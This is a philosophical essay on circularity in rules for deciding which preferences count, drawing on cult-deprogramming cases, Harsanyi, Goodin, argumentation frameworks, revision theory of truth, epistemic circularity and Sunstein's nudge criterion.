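# Circularity in deciding which preferences count

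## Why some preferences are set aside

Economics, law and moral philosophy all give weight to what people prefer. Economists usually measure a person's welfare by how far she gets what she wants. Courts treat her agreement as permission for acts that would otherwise wrong her. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, and often calculate that total from preferences. But hardly anyone counts every preference. A *preference filter* is any rule that determines which preferences count for a given purpose and which are set aside. A preference that passes the filter in use is a *valid preference* for that purpose. Many filters are circular because they rely on the same judgement or procedure whose trustworthiness is in question.

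Suppose a young woman joins a religious group after some weeks of workshops, and her parents believe the group manipulated her. A friend suggests asking her whether she approves of the way she came to her new beliefs. She says she does, because the workshops cured her of a selfishness she had been unable to see. But if the workshops manipulated her, her approval is one of their effects. She would give the same answer whether the group had manipulated her or honestly persuaded her, so her answer doesn't show which happened. This is *self-certification*, in which a procedure is approved on the basis of judgements that it produced or selected.

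A Californian dispute in 1977 came close to this from both sides. Christianity Today's *deprogramming cults fight back* reported that in March a judge placed five adult members of the Unification Church, aged 21 to 26, in their parents' custody for thirty days. The parents had argued that their children were likely to fall for "artful and designing persons", and wanted help from deprogrammers, who try to talk converts out of such groups. Within days the Court of Appeal cut back the parents' powers. Three of the five then signed papers accepting the custody and dismissing their lawyers. The lawyers of the first to sign told the court that they could not establish whether she had done so freely. Sims (1977), writing for the appeal court in *Katz v. Superior Court*, said that it had to dismiss these three members' petitions because of the papers. He found the custody orders for the other two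 unjustified because the statute was too vague, it did not authorise such orders even on the most favourable view of the evidence, and the orders violated religious freedom.

According to Christianity Today, many people come out of deprogramming strongly opposed to a group they had once been willing to die for. If the friend's test were applied to them, they would presumably approve of the deprogramming. A test that depends on present approval therefore favours whichever influence acted on the person last.

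Scholars dispute whether anyone manipulated these converts. A psychiatric study that Thomas Robbins quotes found that newcomers often did not know the church was connected with the workshops, while members reported no overt coercion. A brief published by CESNUR, a centre for research on new religions, goes further and argues that the idea of "coercive persuasion" has no scientific validity. If the brief is right, the converts' approval may be sound. But manipulated converts would express the same approval, so the members' own reports cannot settle the dispute.

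### What can be wrong with a preference

The usual starting point is to take people at their word, because they tend to know their own lives better than others do and because overruling them is insulting. There are several kinds of exceptions. If a man with a nut allergy orders a cake that he wrongly believes is nut-free, a friend who takes it away is not really acting against his wishes. A woman who hands her purse to a robber does prefer losing it to losing her life, but the robber forced that choice on her, so her preference doesn't make the purse a gift.

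Manipulation is less overt than a threat. In 1988 the California Supreme Court considered the case of two former members of the Unification Church, who claimed that recruiters had denied any link with the church and then used subtle techniques of "mind control" on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported that the judges ruled six to one that the two could take their fraud claim to trial. The ruling didn't decide whether the claim was true, but it protected a person's interest in knowing who is trying to change her mind.

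People can also come to want less because their circumstances are bad. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never have had the experience that would prompt them to desire it. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Freedom could be valuable to such a person even though she does not desire it.

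Malice raises a different difficulty, since a malicious preference may be well informed, freely formed and deeply held. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells a comparison by the economist Amartya Sen. In one society, the government moves wealth from a richer person to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it. Suppose each person has the same utility (preference satisfaction) in both societies. Anyone who looks only at utilities must rank the two societies as equal, and most people find this unacceptable.

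The philosopher R. M. Hare defended the utilitarian count. He argued that no real persecutor wants his victims gone so badly that his satisfaction outweighs their suffering, and that ordinary moral intuitions are a poor guide to fantastic cases in which he does. Chang replies that the persecutors' desires need not be extraordinary if there are enough persecutors. Suppose *N* persecutors gain *g* each and *M* victims lose *h* each. The total rises whenever *Ng* > *Mh*, or equivalently *N/M* > *h/g*. For any *g* above zero, a large enough ratio of persecutors to victims meets this condition. This arithmetic is hard to escape, so a utilitarian who wants to rule out persecution on principle needs a filter that excludes the persecutors' satisfaction from the count.

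### Three questions a preference may be asked to settle

An *authoritative preference* is one that is entitled to settle a question, such as what is good for a person, what she has consented to, or what a group should do. Whether a preference is authoritative depends on the question. Harsanyi (1998), in *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, treats living well from one's own point of view and living well from a moral point of view as separate problems. Consent is a separate question too, since people may consent to things that do them no good.

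A medical example from the political philosopher Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* shows the difference. It concerns treatments that rarely work but carry no direct risk. A paraplegic man agrees to an experimental procedure that might let him walk. His doctors have told him the odds, nobody has pressured him, and his wish is settled. His preference is valid as consent, so the doctors may go ahead. But his consent doesn't settle whether the treatment is good for him. While he waits for the result, he puts off planning for life in a wheelchair, and Goodin argues that, by the patient's own values, the harm of this delay can outweigh a slim chance of success. His consent also doesn't settle whether a public health service should offer the treatment. Goodin suggests that there might be whole classes of such treatments it should not offer, because desperate people overrate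 their chances.

Anyone who complains that a filter is too strict or too lax needs to say for what purpose. Others may have to respect a competent adult's foolish choice as a matter of consent, even if it is poor evidence of her welfare. James Mirrlees, an economist who contributed to the volume edited by Sen and Williams, argues that people can be wrong about their own well-being, for instance if they give too little weight to experiences far in the future. Correcting for that mistake when measuring welfare does not show that anyone may force the correction on the people who make it.

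### What a filter depends on

Filters also differ in what they depend on. A content filter depends on what the preference is for. It excludes a wish to see someone suffer, whatever its origin, but would allow the convert's wish to pray with her new friends. A filter of causal history depends on how the preference arose. Anyone applying one to the convert would want to know what the recruiters told her and perhaps how much they let her sleep. A filter of present endorsement, which her friend proposed, depends on whether she now endorses the preference. The remaining approach, *idealisation*, replaces a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under improved conditions. When the improvement is full knowledge of the facts, this is called a full-information account.

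These filters can easily give different results. Suppose the recruiters lied to the convert about who they were, but she has since learned the truth, forgiven the lie and stayed. Her preference fails the history filter but passes the endorsement filter. It might pass or fail the idealisation filter, depending on whether the improved conditions include a year away from the group.

Filters of history and of endorsement are *content-neutral* because they depend on how a preference was formed or is held, not on what it is for. Idealising filters are also neutral, provided the improved conditions don't include having better values. Content-neutral filters appeal to liberals because officials can apply them without ruling that one way of life is better than another. However, they may let through the preferences of a calm, well-informed sadist who approves of his own sadism.

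### Harsanyi's true preferences

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, met this difficulty by applying two filters in turn. His essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's volume, starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Harsanyi accepts that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but he thinks this can only mean that the want conflicts with something they prefer at a deeper level.

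He therefore distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those that people show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. True preferences are those that a person would have if she knew every relevant fact, reasoned carefully throughout, and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice. A want is rational if it is consistent with her true preferences. Only true preferences count towards social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to maximise. The man with the nut allergy shows the idea at its best, because correcting one belief removes his preference for the cake without anyone telling him what to value.

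Harsanyi saw that this would not remove malice, since a sadist might think hard, learn every fact and remain a sadist. So he also excludes some preferences because of their content, namely those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where they are someone's true preferences. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi writes that the spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

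Correcting mistakes appeals to the person's own preferences, but excluding malice appeals to a moral premise that the malicious person may reject, so it is not an application of preference autonomy. Harsanyi acknowledges that the premise has limits. He says at the end of the essay that reason can establish only conditional commands, of the form "if you want to act as an impartially sympathetic observer would approve, do this". In a note on the philosopher Leonard Nelson, he also admits that Nelson offered no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and that a satisfactory theory of the subject would be a major step forward. Sadism is easy to classify, but envy is harder because a poor man's resentment of a rich neighbour may contain a fair complaint about how the neighbour got rich, and Harsanyi's list does not help separate the complaint from the ill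 will.

### Goodin's laundering of preferences

Goodin tries to base more of the filter on what people themselves want. He argues against the common view that a society should deal with nasty preferences through rights. On that view, officials count everybody's preferences, and rights then block the worst results. Goodin calls such rights output filters because they remove options at the end of the decision. He prefers input filters, or "laundering", in which officials refuse to count certain preferences in the first place.

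Goodin gives two reasons for preferring them. The first is that a familiar defence of rights is circular. John Stuart Mill held that society should leave private conduct alone, and he counted conduct as private if it did not damage those interests of other people that ought to count as rights. Nobody can then justify the rights by appealing to privacy, since the definition of "private" already contains them. The second reason concerns respect. A government that weighs its citizens' wish to humiliate a minority insults that minority, even if a constitutional right later stops the policy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had worried about the same wishes, which he called external preferences because they are about what other people should get.

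Goodin offers five grounds on which officials may refuse to count what someone wants, and the most persuasive concern conflicts inside one person. People's choices do not always reflect their preferences. If a smoker has repeatedly tried to quit, her failed attempts are better evidence of what she wants than her next cigarette. People also have preferences about their preferences. Officials do not disrespect someone who wishes he were free of a craving if they side with that wish. Sometimes the higher preference is only implicit, as when a driver refuses to wear a seat belt although all his life plans depend on staying healthy.

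Goodin uses Hegel's paradox of master and slave to extend the idea of implicit preference to the sadist. A master wants recognition from his slave, but recognition from someone he treats as a thing is worthless to him. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist enjoys humiliating people only because society acknowledges their dignity; otherwise he might as well kick a dog. His pleasure therefore commits him to wanting public policy to uphold that dignity. The argument is ingenious, but it applies only to sadists who care about status, not to those who simply like to watch pain.

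The other two grounds involve more than a single person. One is that people may agree to give up their wishes to meddle in each other's lives if everyone else does the same. This bargain appeals to anyone who might one day be meddled with, but much less to a secure majority. Goodin concedes that when a majority will never need a minority's forbearance, only moral principles the majority has internalized can explain why it tolerates rules protecting that minority. His last ground is Harsanyi's argument from sympathy, which Goodin bases on the logic of adding up preferences rather than on anyone's particular wants.

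Even the grounds that concern a single person require ranking that person's preferences. If preferences differ only in strength, Goodin notes, there is no reason to favour a weak wish to be rid of a craving over the strong craving. To justify favouring the wish, he has to appeal to people's self-image and self-respect, or to a distinction between what they value and what merely moves them. He also accepts that a society may want to launder more preferences than his five grounds allow, and that it must then rely on ideals that do not come from people's wants.

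Someone has to launder preferences by filtering out those that should not count. Goodin observes that citizens do some of this themselves, since in public debate they tend to put forward principled preferences and hold back selfish ones. He leaves the rest to policy-makers, who are to go by preferences that people already have. He finds their paternalism easier to accept where people will eventually be grateful to an official who has done them a service, because elections can then serve as a check afterward. But a convert to a church and a former member who has been deprogrammed are both grateful for what was done to them, so gratitude is good evidence of a service only if the treatment did not itself produce the gratitude. The official has also already decided which of a person's conflicting preferences is the deeper one. Harsanyi's proposal has a similar gap, since someone must determine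 which state of mind is most conducive to rational choice, and the convert is sure that she is in it now. Neither Harsanyi nor Goodin explains who or what is to certify the method of filtering preferences.

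## What makes a preference filter circular

Officials who wanted to certify a filter could define a valid preference, gather evidence that their method picks out the right preferences, or ask another authority to approve the method. Each approach can fail in a different way.

A *circular definition* of "valid" fails because it uses "valid" to explain what "valid" means. Suppose the officials write that a preference is valid if the person's valid preferences support it. Nobody can apply this without already knowing which of her preferences are valid, which is what the definition was meant to establish.

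Even when a preference filter's definition isn't circular, the evidence for it can be, if the filter is judged by its own results. A retreat centre might say that a guest's preference is valid if she still has it after a week of silence. This definition isn't circular, because anyone can check it by asking her on the eighth day. But the centre also claims that silence brings out what people really want, and its evidence is what guests say on the eighth day. Guests would say the same things if silence merely made them suggestible, so their answers can't show which explanation is right.

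A *regress* can occur without a circle. One panel approves the centre's method, a second panel approves the first panel's judgement, a third approves the second's, and so on. If nobody may rely on a panel until another has approved it, nobody may ever rely on any of them. In practice, people halt at a *stopping point*, a rule or judgement they use without further approval.

These faults need different fixes. Better wording can remove a circular definition, but it won't help the retreat centre, which needs evidence from somewhere other than its guests' eighth day. Appointing more panels doesn't fix a regress, because it only makes the regress longer.

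### The argument that no filter escapes

A general argument suggests that every filter must run into one of these difficulties. It goes as follows.

1. A rule that sets some people's preferences aside needs a justification.
2. Any justification rests partly on judgements about what makes a preference deserve to count.
3. Each of those judgements passes the filter in question, passes a different filter, or passes no filter.
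4. If it passes the same filter, the filter is certifying itself.
5. If it passes a different filter, that filter needs a justification too, and the argument starts again.
6. If it passes no filter, someone has exempted it from the scrutiny that other attitudes must undergo.

The conclusion is that every filter depends on self-certification, a regress or an unexamined stopping point.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a person whose wish the officials overrule can fairly ask why. The second can be true even if much of a justification consists of plain facts. The fact that recruiters hid their link with a church, for instance, counts against a convert's preference only if deception of that kind matters, and that is a judgement. The third premise covers every possibility, though one filter may rest on several judgements that fall under different options.

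The later premises are more open to question. The judgements behind a sound filter may well pass it, so passing isn't a fault in itself. But that result, like the convert's approval of her recruitment, can be correct without counting as evidence.

On the fifth premise, a chain of different filters might not go on forever, because it can loop back to its start. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, argues that loops are inevitable in any large enough set of relations of inductive support. Two propositions may support each other, or a long chain of support may return to where it began. If he is right about evidence in general, finding a circle behind a filter is unsurprising, and critics still have to show that the circle does harm.

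The exemption in the sixth premise is often harmless. A filter for malice, for example, does not need to check arithmetic. The exemption becomes suspect when the exempted judgement is the kind the filter is meant to screen, such as an addict's opinion about which of his own motives to trust.

Attempts to justify deduction face similar options. *Haack, Dummett, and the Justification of Deduction*, a blog essay on two philosophers of logic, lists three. One can lay the rules down by definition, justify them by further rules that need justifying in turn, or let two sets of rules justify each other. Hardly anyone gives up deduction because of this. Rejecting preference filters for the same reason would mean rejecting deduction too, unless filters have some defect that deduction lacks. One possible defect is that it is very easy to construct rival filters that each meet their own standards.

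### A gambler's four attitudes

In an invented case, a gambler has a desire to gamble (*p*) and a resolve to stop (*q*). He also has two views about which of his attitudes to trust. One is that products of compulsion do not count (*r*), and the other is that products of shame do not count (*s*). He applies *r* to his desire, *p*, and also to *s*, because he suspects that his craving drew him to *s*. He applies *s* to his resolve, *q*, and also to *r*, because he began to talk of compulsion only after his family had shamed him.

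So *r* disqualifies *p* and *s*, while *s* disqualifies *q* and *r*. To sort them out, the gambler adopts the rule that an attitude is valid if and only if no valid attitude disqualifies it. The rule is circular because "valid" appears on both sides of the "if and only if". It is still reasonable, since an invalid attitude should not be able to disqualify others.

One can still test a proposed answer by applying the rule to it. A *self-consistent verdict* is an assignment of valid or invalid to each preference that stays the same when a circular rule is applied to it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. If only *r* and *q* are valid, then *r* disqualifies *p* and *s*, nothing valid disqualifies *r* or *q*, and the rule returns {*r*, *q*}. If only *s* and *p* are valid, then *s* disqualifies *q* and *r*, nothing valid disqualifies *s* or *p*, and the rule returns {*s*, *p*}. These are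 the only two self-consistent verdicts, because *r* is valid exactly when *s* is not, and whichever of them is valid determines whether *p* and *q* are valid.

The gambler should stop if the first verdict is right, and he may keep gambling if the second is. Accepting either verdict means dismissing the other as a symptom, and the rule gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

He might hope to reach an answer by revision, which means starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the rule to the latest result. If he starts by treating all four attitudes as valid, each has a valid attitude against it, so the rule declares all four invalid. On the next round, no valid attitude is left to disqualify them, so all four become valid again, and the process alternates between all and none forever.

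The second case adds a fact, *u*. The gambler's only reason for *s* was a leaflet citing a clinical study of shame, and the journal confirms that someone fabricated the study. This fact disqualifies *s*, and none of the gambler's attitudes disqualifies *u*. The table lists the attitudes that the rule declares valid at each step, with *u* included in the second case.

| Step | Without *u* | With *u* |
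|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *u* |
| 1 | none | *u* |
| 2 | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* | *p*, *q*, *r*, *u* |
| 3 | none | *q*, *r*, *u* |
| 4 | *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* | *q*, *r*, *u* |

With *u* included, only *u* is valid after the first step, because *r* and *s* still disqualify everything else. At the second step, *u* is the only preference that can disqualify others, and it excludes only *s*. At the third step, *r* is valid again and disqualifies *p*, after which nothing changes. Other starting guesses lead to the same result, {*u*, *r*, *q*}, in at most four steps.

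The journal's records supply an *independent standard*, a criterion whose result does not depend on the preferences or procedure being judged. Someone must also judge that a view supported only by a fabricated study should not count. The justification ends with that judgement, but people who favour *s* can accept it as readily as people who favour *r*, because neither view involves favouring fabricated evidence.

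Facts about when the gambler formed each view could also settle this apparent clash of principles. The view *r* disqualifies *s* only if *s* came from compulsion. If he held *s* before he first placed a bet, *r* does not disqualify it, and {*s*, *p*} is the only self-consistent verdict left. If he held *r* before his family first shamed him, *s* does not disqualify *r*, and only {*r*, *q*} remains.

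Some arrangements have no consistent verdict. Suppose attitude *a* disqualifies *b*, *b* disqualifies *c*, and *c* disqualifies *a*. If *a* is valid, then *b* is invalid, so *c* is valid and disqualifies *a*. If *a* is invalid, then *b* is valid, so *c* is invalid and nothing valid disqualifies *a*, which makes *a* valid. A ring of four attitudes has two consistent verdicts, in each of which every second attitude is valid.

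### Attacking arguments and revisable definitions

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out the same structure for arguments in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which, and ignores their content. He calls a set of arguments a stable extension if its members don't attack one another and together they attack every argument outside the set. He notes that a set is stable exactly when it consists of all the arguments it does not attack. This is the gambler's rule, with attitudes in place of arguments and disqualification in place of attack. The gambler's two self-consistent verdicts are two stable extensions.

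Dung illustrates such rivalry with a stock example about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Republican, so he was presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, so he presumably was one. Each argument attacks the other, and either can be accepted on its own.

A cautious reasoner need not pick one, and can instead use what Dung calls the grounded extension. In a small dispute, the reasoner can build it by first accepting the arguments that no argument attacks, then repeatedly adding any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, until there is nothing to add. The result is empty for Nixon and for the gambler without *u*, since each of the gambler's four attitudes is attacked. This avoids favouring either side, but the gambler still has to decide whether to go to the casino.

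With *u*, the cautious method gives an answer. It accepts *u* first, then *q* and *r*, because *u* attacks their only attacker, *s*. It never accepts *p*, which *r* still attacks. Dung also proves that a dispute has exactly one stable extension if it contains no endless chain of attacks. That theorem doesn't cover the gambler, because *r* and *s* still attack each other in a circle, even though the outside fact *u* settles the answer.

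Dung illustrates a dispute with no stable extension with a love triangle. Each of three people prefers the next to everyone else, so no pairing among them is stable. Researchers in his field often took such a result as a sign of an error in the description. Dung replied that the description may be accurate and the problem may lie in the situation itself. Likewise, an official who finds no consistent verdict about a person's attitudes may have described that person correctly, but he still has no verdict to act on.

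The logicians Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap studied circular definitions without trying to ban them. Orilia and Varzi, reviewing the pair's 1993 book in *Truth and Circular Definitions*, say the book's basic thesis is that many central concepts are inherently circular. Gupta and Stephen Mackereth give an example in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions. They define something as *G* if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is *G*, or if it is Aristotle and is not *G*. Socrates is *G*, and anyone other than these three is not. Plato keeps whatever status one first gives him, while Aristotle's status changes every time one applies the definition.

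Gupta and Belnap treat such a definition as a rule for revising guesses. A verdict is categorical if revision settles on it whatever the starting guess, and a case with no categorical verdict is pathological. All four of the gambler's attitudes are pathological until *u* arrives, and then every verdict becomes categorical. The three attitudes in the ring behave like the Aristotle case and like the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains that the liar sentence flips between true and not true at each revision.

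Gupta and Belnap's theory shows that circular definitions can be legitimate, but it gives less support to circular filters. It assumes that each revision is at least as good as the guess it replaces. That is a fair way to model how people reason about truth, but it is less convincing for a gambler whose attitudes have just gone from all valid to all invalid. A court or clinic also has to decide what to do with a person whose case is pathological, whereas a logician can simply record that it is.

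### When a circle does no harm

Some definitions only look circular. Mathematicians define powers by setting *m*<sup>0</sup> = 1 and *m*<sup>*n*+1</sup> = *m*<sup>*n*</sup> × *m*. The second clause uses powers to define powers, but applying it to 2<sup>3</sup> leads down through 2<sup>2</sup> and 2<sup>1</sup> to 2<sup>0</sup>, which the first clause sets to 1. A filter could work the same way if each preference were tested only against more basic ones and the most basic were tested some other way.

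Other circles remain even when everything is written out, and may still be harmless. In "Two Types of Circularity", the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished accounts that merely use the concept they explain from accounts that nobody can apply without first knowing the answer, which he called inferentially circular. Suppose that, under a rule, Anna's preference is valid if her doctor knows that it is valid. To confirm that the doctor knows this, one must first confirm that the preference is valid, because nobody can know something false. If the rule requires only that the doctor believes it is valid, one can ask him. The rule still uses the word "valid", but only to describe his opinion, so one can apply it without first knowing whether the preference is valid.

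Even the first version has some use, because an inquirer who finds that the doctor doesn't believe the preference is valid can conclude that the doctor doesn't know it is valid. The philosopher Burgess pointed out this difference between confirming and refuting, and he also thought the test too strict. Many philosophers hold that a thing is red if it looks red to suitable observers in normal conditions, but proving that observers are suitable may require already knowing which things are red. Burgess replied that people usually need only good enough grounds, not proof, to say that something is red, and they can get those grounds without already knowing the answer. The same leniency would help an account of valid preferences that appeals to a clear-headed self, if a clear head has ordinary signs, such as being sober and having slept. Some philosophers go further and accept this kind of circularity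 about value itself.

A rule can be easy to apply, though, and still rely on the wrong judgment. "A preference is valid if the person who has it believes it valid" passes Humberstone's test, because we can apply it by asking that person. It also makes the convert's approval decisive, whatever produced that approval. Removing harmful circularity from a definition therefore doesn't solve the problem of self-certification.

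Epistemologists face that problem with the senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could establish that sense perception is reliable. If you believe, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking too, but then I am trusting perception. A camera doesn't help, because somebody must look at the photograph. Alston imagines collecting a long record of perceptual beliefs and finding 97 per cent of them true. An argument from this record does not include "Perception is reliable" among its premises, so it isn't circular in the way that "*p*, therefore *p*" is, but whoever assembles the premises relies on perception to do so. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source basic if nobody can support its reliability without drawing on it, and suggests that memory and reasoning are basic as well.

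He was mostly optimistic about justifying such sources. If people may trust perception without first proving it reliable, they can use it to gather evidence, including evidence about perception. Jonathan Vogel gave an example that makes this look too easy. A driver who has never checked her petrol gauge reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. She does this every day until she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If trusting a gauge that happens to be reliable is enough for knowledge, she seems to have learned that it is reliable without ever testing it. Epistemologists call this *bootstrapping*, and most find it unacceptable.

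Some say the driver's mistake was to trust an unchecked gauge about anything, including petrol, in the first place. On that view, using a doubtful source to judge itself is not specially wrong. Circular support for basic sources is also still disputed. Ernest Sosa defends it, and *Reflective knowledge and epistemic circularity* disputes his arguments. Whoever is right, Alston's record contains some failures, because a second look can contradict a first, whereas the driver's record will always be perfect, because she checks each reading against itself.

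### Three questions for any filter

*Could it have returned a different verdict?* The driver's method could not. For a preference filter the bare possibility of another answer is too little, since even a manipulated convert is able to say that she disapproves of her recruitment. What matters is how much likelier she is to approve if the recruiters persuaded her honestly. By Bayes' rule, her approval multiplies the odds in favour of honest persuasion by

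*P*(approves | honestly persuaded) / *P*(approves | manipulated).

If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and her approval does not change the odds. If manipulated converts approve only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and her approval is weak evidence. These figures are invented, but they show that self-certification is a matter of degree. A long absence from the group might raise the ratio if it made manipulated converts more likely to disapprove of how they joined.

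*Does it exclude rival filters?* The gambler's view *r* supports a consistent verdict, but so does *s*. Telling him that his attitudes now fit together doesn't help, because they would also fit together on the opposite verdict. The thesis *A "Veritable Jekyll and Hyde"* describes a similar objection to sources that vouch for themselves. Critics object that if any source may do this, nobody can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and they compare it to asking a murder suspect whether he is being sincere. A defender of a filter should therefore try the same defence on its strongest rival. If the defence works equally well for the rival, it supports neither filter.

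One way to judge a circular definition is to ask whether anything outside the circle constrains it. The forum post *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* points out that if a big dog is defined as one that isn't small, and a small dog as one that isn't big, any dog could be either. The post contrasts this with a statistical method for sorting data points into clusters, which assigns each point to the cluster that fits it best and describes each cluster by averaging its points. Each step depends on the other, but the points are fixed, and a bad description fits them badly. Different starting guesses can still produce different clusters, so an outside constraint may narrow the answers without reducing them to one.

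A filter can also leave only one answer without any outside constraint. The encyclopedia's entry on truth gives three sentences: the first states that the second or the third is true, the second that the first is true, and the third that the first is not true. Whatever the initial guess, three rounds of revision make the first two true and the third not, without using any facts about the world. A clinic could get a similar result for the gambler by decreeing that nothing may disqualify *r*. Only {*r*, *q*} would then survive, and he would have to stop. But if a casino made the same decree about *s*, he would have to carry on.

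## Preferences produced by the choice setting under review

An employer can set out a choice so that one of an employee's attitudes wins, with a result similar to that of a decree, if employees then come to like whatever they end up with. This complicates the debate about nudges, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge changes how a choice is set up in a way that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. Moving fruit to the front of a cafeteria is a nudge, but taxing cake is not.

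Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by whether it makes choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that he and Thaler accept a mild form of paternalism and use this criterion to limit what paternalists may do. He wants choice architects, the people who design the setting of a choice, to respect people's ends, just as a satellite navigation device finds a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

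### Sunstein's three categories

In the easiest cases, the chooser already has a clear preference and the nudge helps her act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine, but he sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a very good idea, but she doesn't get around to it, and she joins only when the university begins to enrol everyone who does not opt out. Both are glad afterwards, and their approval does not depend on the nudge because they already wanted these results.

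Sunstein's next category covers problems of self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits when the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. His judgement also has a source outside the nudge, since he wanted to stop before he saw the pictures.

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) accepted that the criterion makes sense in such cases, but doubted that they are common. Sunstein responded by asking about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70 per cent said they did. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) pointed out that Sunstein began the question with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. His wording may therefore have partly produced the answers. Sugden preferred to look at how many people accept constraints on themselves. A British betting firm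 let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This figure is hard to interpret, because a gambler may know that he has a problem and still not use the lock.

The hard cases are in Sunstein's remaining category, where people have no clear preference beforehand or where the nudge changes the one they had. Mary starts out in a Bronze health plan, which costs less than the alternatives but covers less. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but if she had started out in the more expensive Gold plan, which covers more, she would have preferred Gold. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it and stresses how much he has to lose if he doesn't, he agrees. He also agrees if the doctor advises against it and stresses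 how much he has to lose if he does.

Mary and Thomas have *context-dependent preferences*, which change with how the same options are presented. Both are invented, but experimenters have found similar effects. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, cites a study in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar to have at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon.

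### Why Mary's approval cannot choose her plan

Suppose Mary's employer wants to follow the criterion when deciding which plan to make the default. Mary will judge whichever plan he starts her in, Bronze or Gold, to be better, so her judgement gives him no reason to pick one over the other. Sugden concludes that a judgement that depends on the context cannot determine the context in which someone should choose. The employer has the same difficulty as the gambler with two self-consistent verdicts.

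Sunstein describes Mary and Thomas as content once they have chosen, but Sugden argues that Sunstein isn't entitled to assume this. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that presents the facts the other way round, and wish he had refused. If his preference depends on context, it may keep changing after the nudge. The criterion can then guide the doctor only if there is some way to decide which of Thomas's judgements to trust.

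Thomas's case is less clear than Mary's because the doctor gives advice as well as framing the facts, and a sensible patient treats a doctor's advice as evidence. Thomas could reason the same way in both worlds and reach different conclusions because he has heard different recommendations. Mary might also take the default for a recommendation. However, this doesn't help the designer of the setting, who knows whether there is a good reason for the advice or the default, and the chooser's agreement doesn't create one if there is none.

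Sunstein replies that the criterion still rules out some options. Gretchen, another of his characters, has no behavioural bias and likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria. After the employer makes salad and fruit more prominent, she chooses them and likes them a lot. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the criterion. An employer could likewise reject any health plan that Mary would resent after being enrolled in it. The criterion does constrain employers, but less so as nudges become better at changing what people like. Sunstein finds this uncomfortable, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

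Sunstein says that choosing between options that pass, such as Bronze and Gold, requires some analysis of welfare itself. Choice architects could study directly how well people's lives go, or find out what informed people typically select when they have to make an active choice. Either inquiry could favour Gold for Mary, even though she would have approved of Bronze just as happily. But the employer would then be choosing between the plans on some basis other than Mary's judgement.

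### Purifying the preferences

One way to keep relying on the chooser's own judgement is to look for a preference that underlies the varying ones. Thaler and Sunstein write that people make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. According to Sugden, the obvious reading of "as judged by themselves" is that it refers to what people would choose without these errors. *Preference purification* is the attempt to infer these hidden, or latent, preferences from what people actually choose and say. It resembles Harsanyi's move from manifest preferences to true ones, but it mainly aims to remove the effect of context.

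In 2016, Sugden and his colleagues Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticised this project for treating a human being as an inner rational agent surrounded by an error-prone psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has stable preferences that do not depend on context, and economists try to recover them by removing the distortions of the shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that no psychological theory gives a reason to believe in such an agent. People may instead construct many of their preferences when they choose.

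They also object that economists have no independent criterion of error. If a latent preference is what someone would choose without error, and an error is whatever keeps her from choosing what she latently prefers, neither can be identified without the other. This matters in Gretchen's case because she makes no error, by stipulation, yet the cafeteria display still changes what she eats. Removing errors from her reasoning would therefore not change the display's effect.

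Sugden finds a gap in *Nudge*'s argument about obesity. Thaler and Sunstein start from evidence that obesity is unhealthy and infer that many overweight Americans must be choosing badly, without identifying particular mistakes in those people's reasoning. The inference may be right, but it rests on a judgement about health that those people may not share. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and always thinks he is eating sensibly. An expert may have good reason to disagree, but the judgement that Bill would be better off eating less fat is then the expert's.

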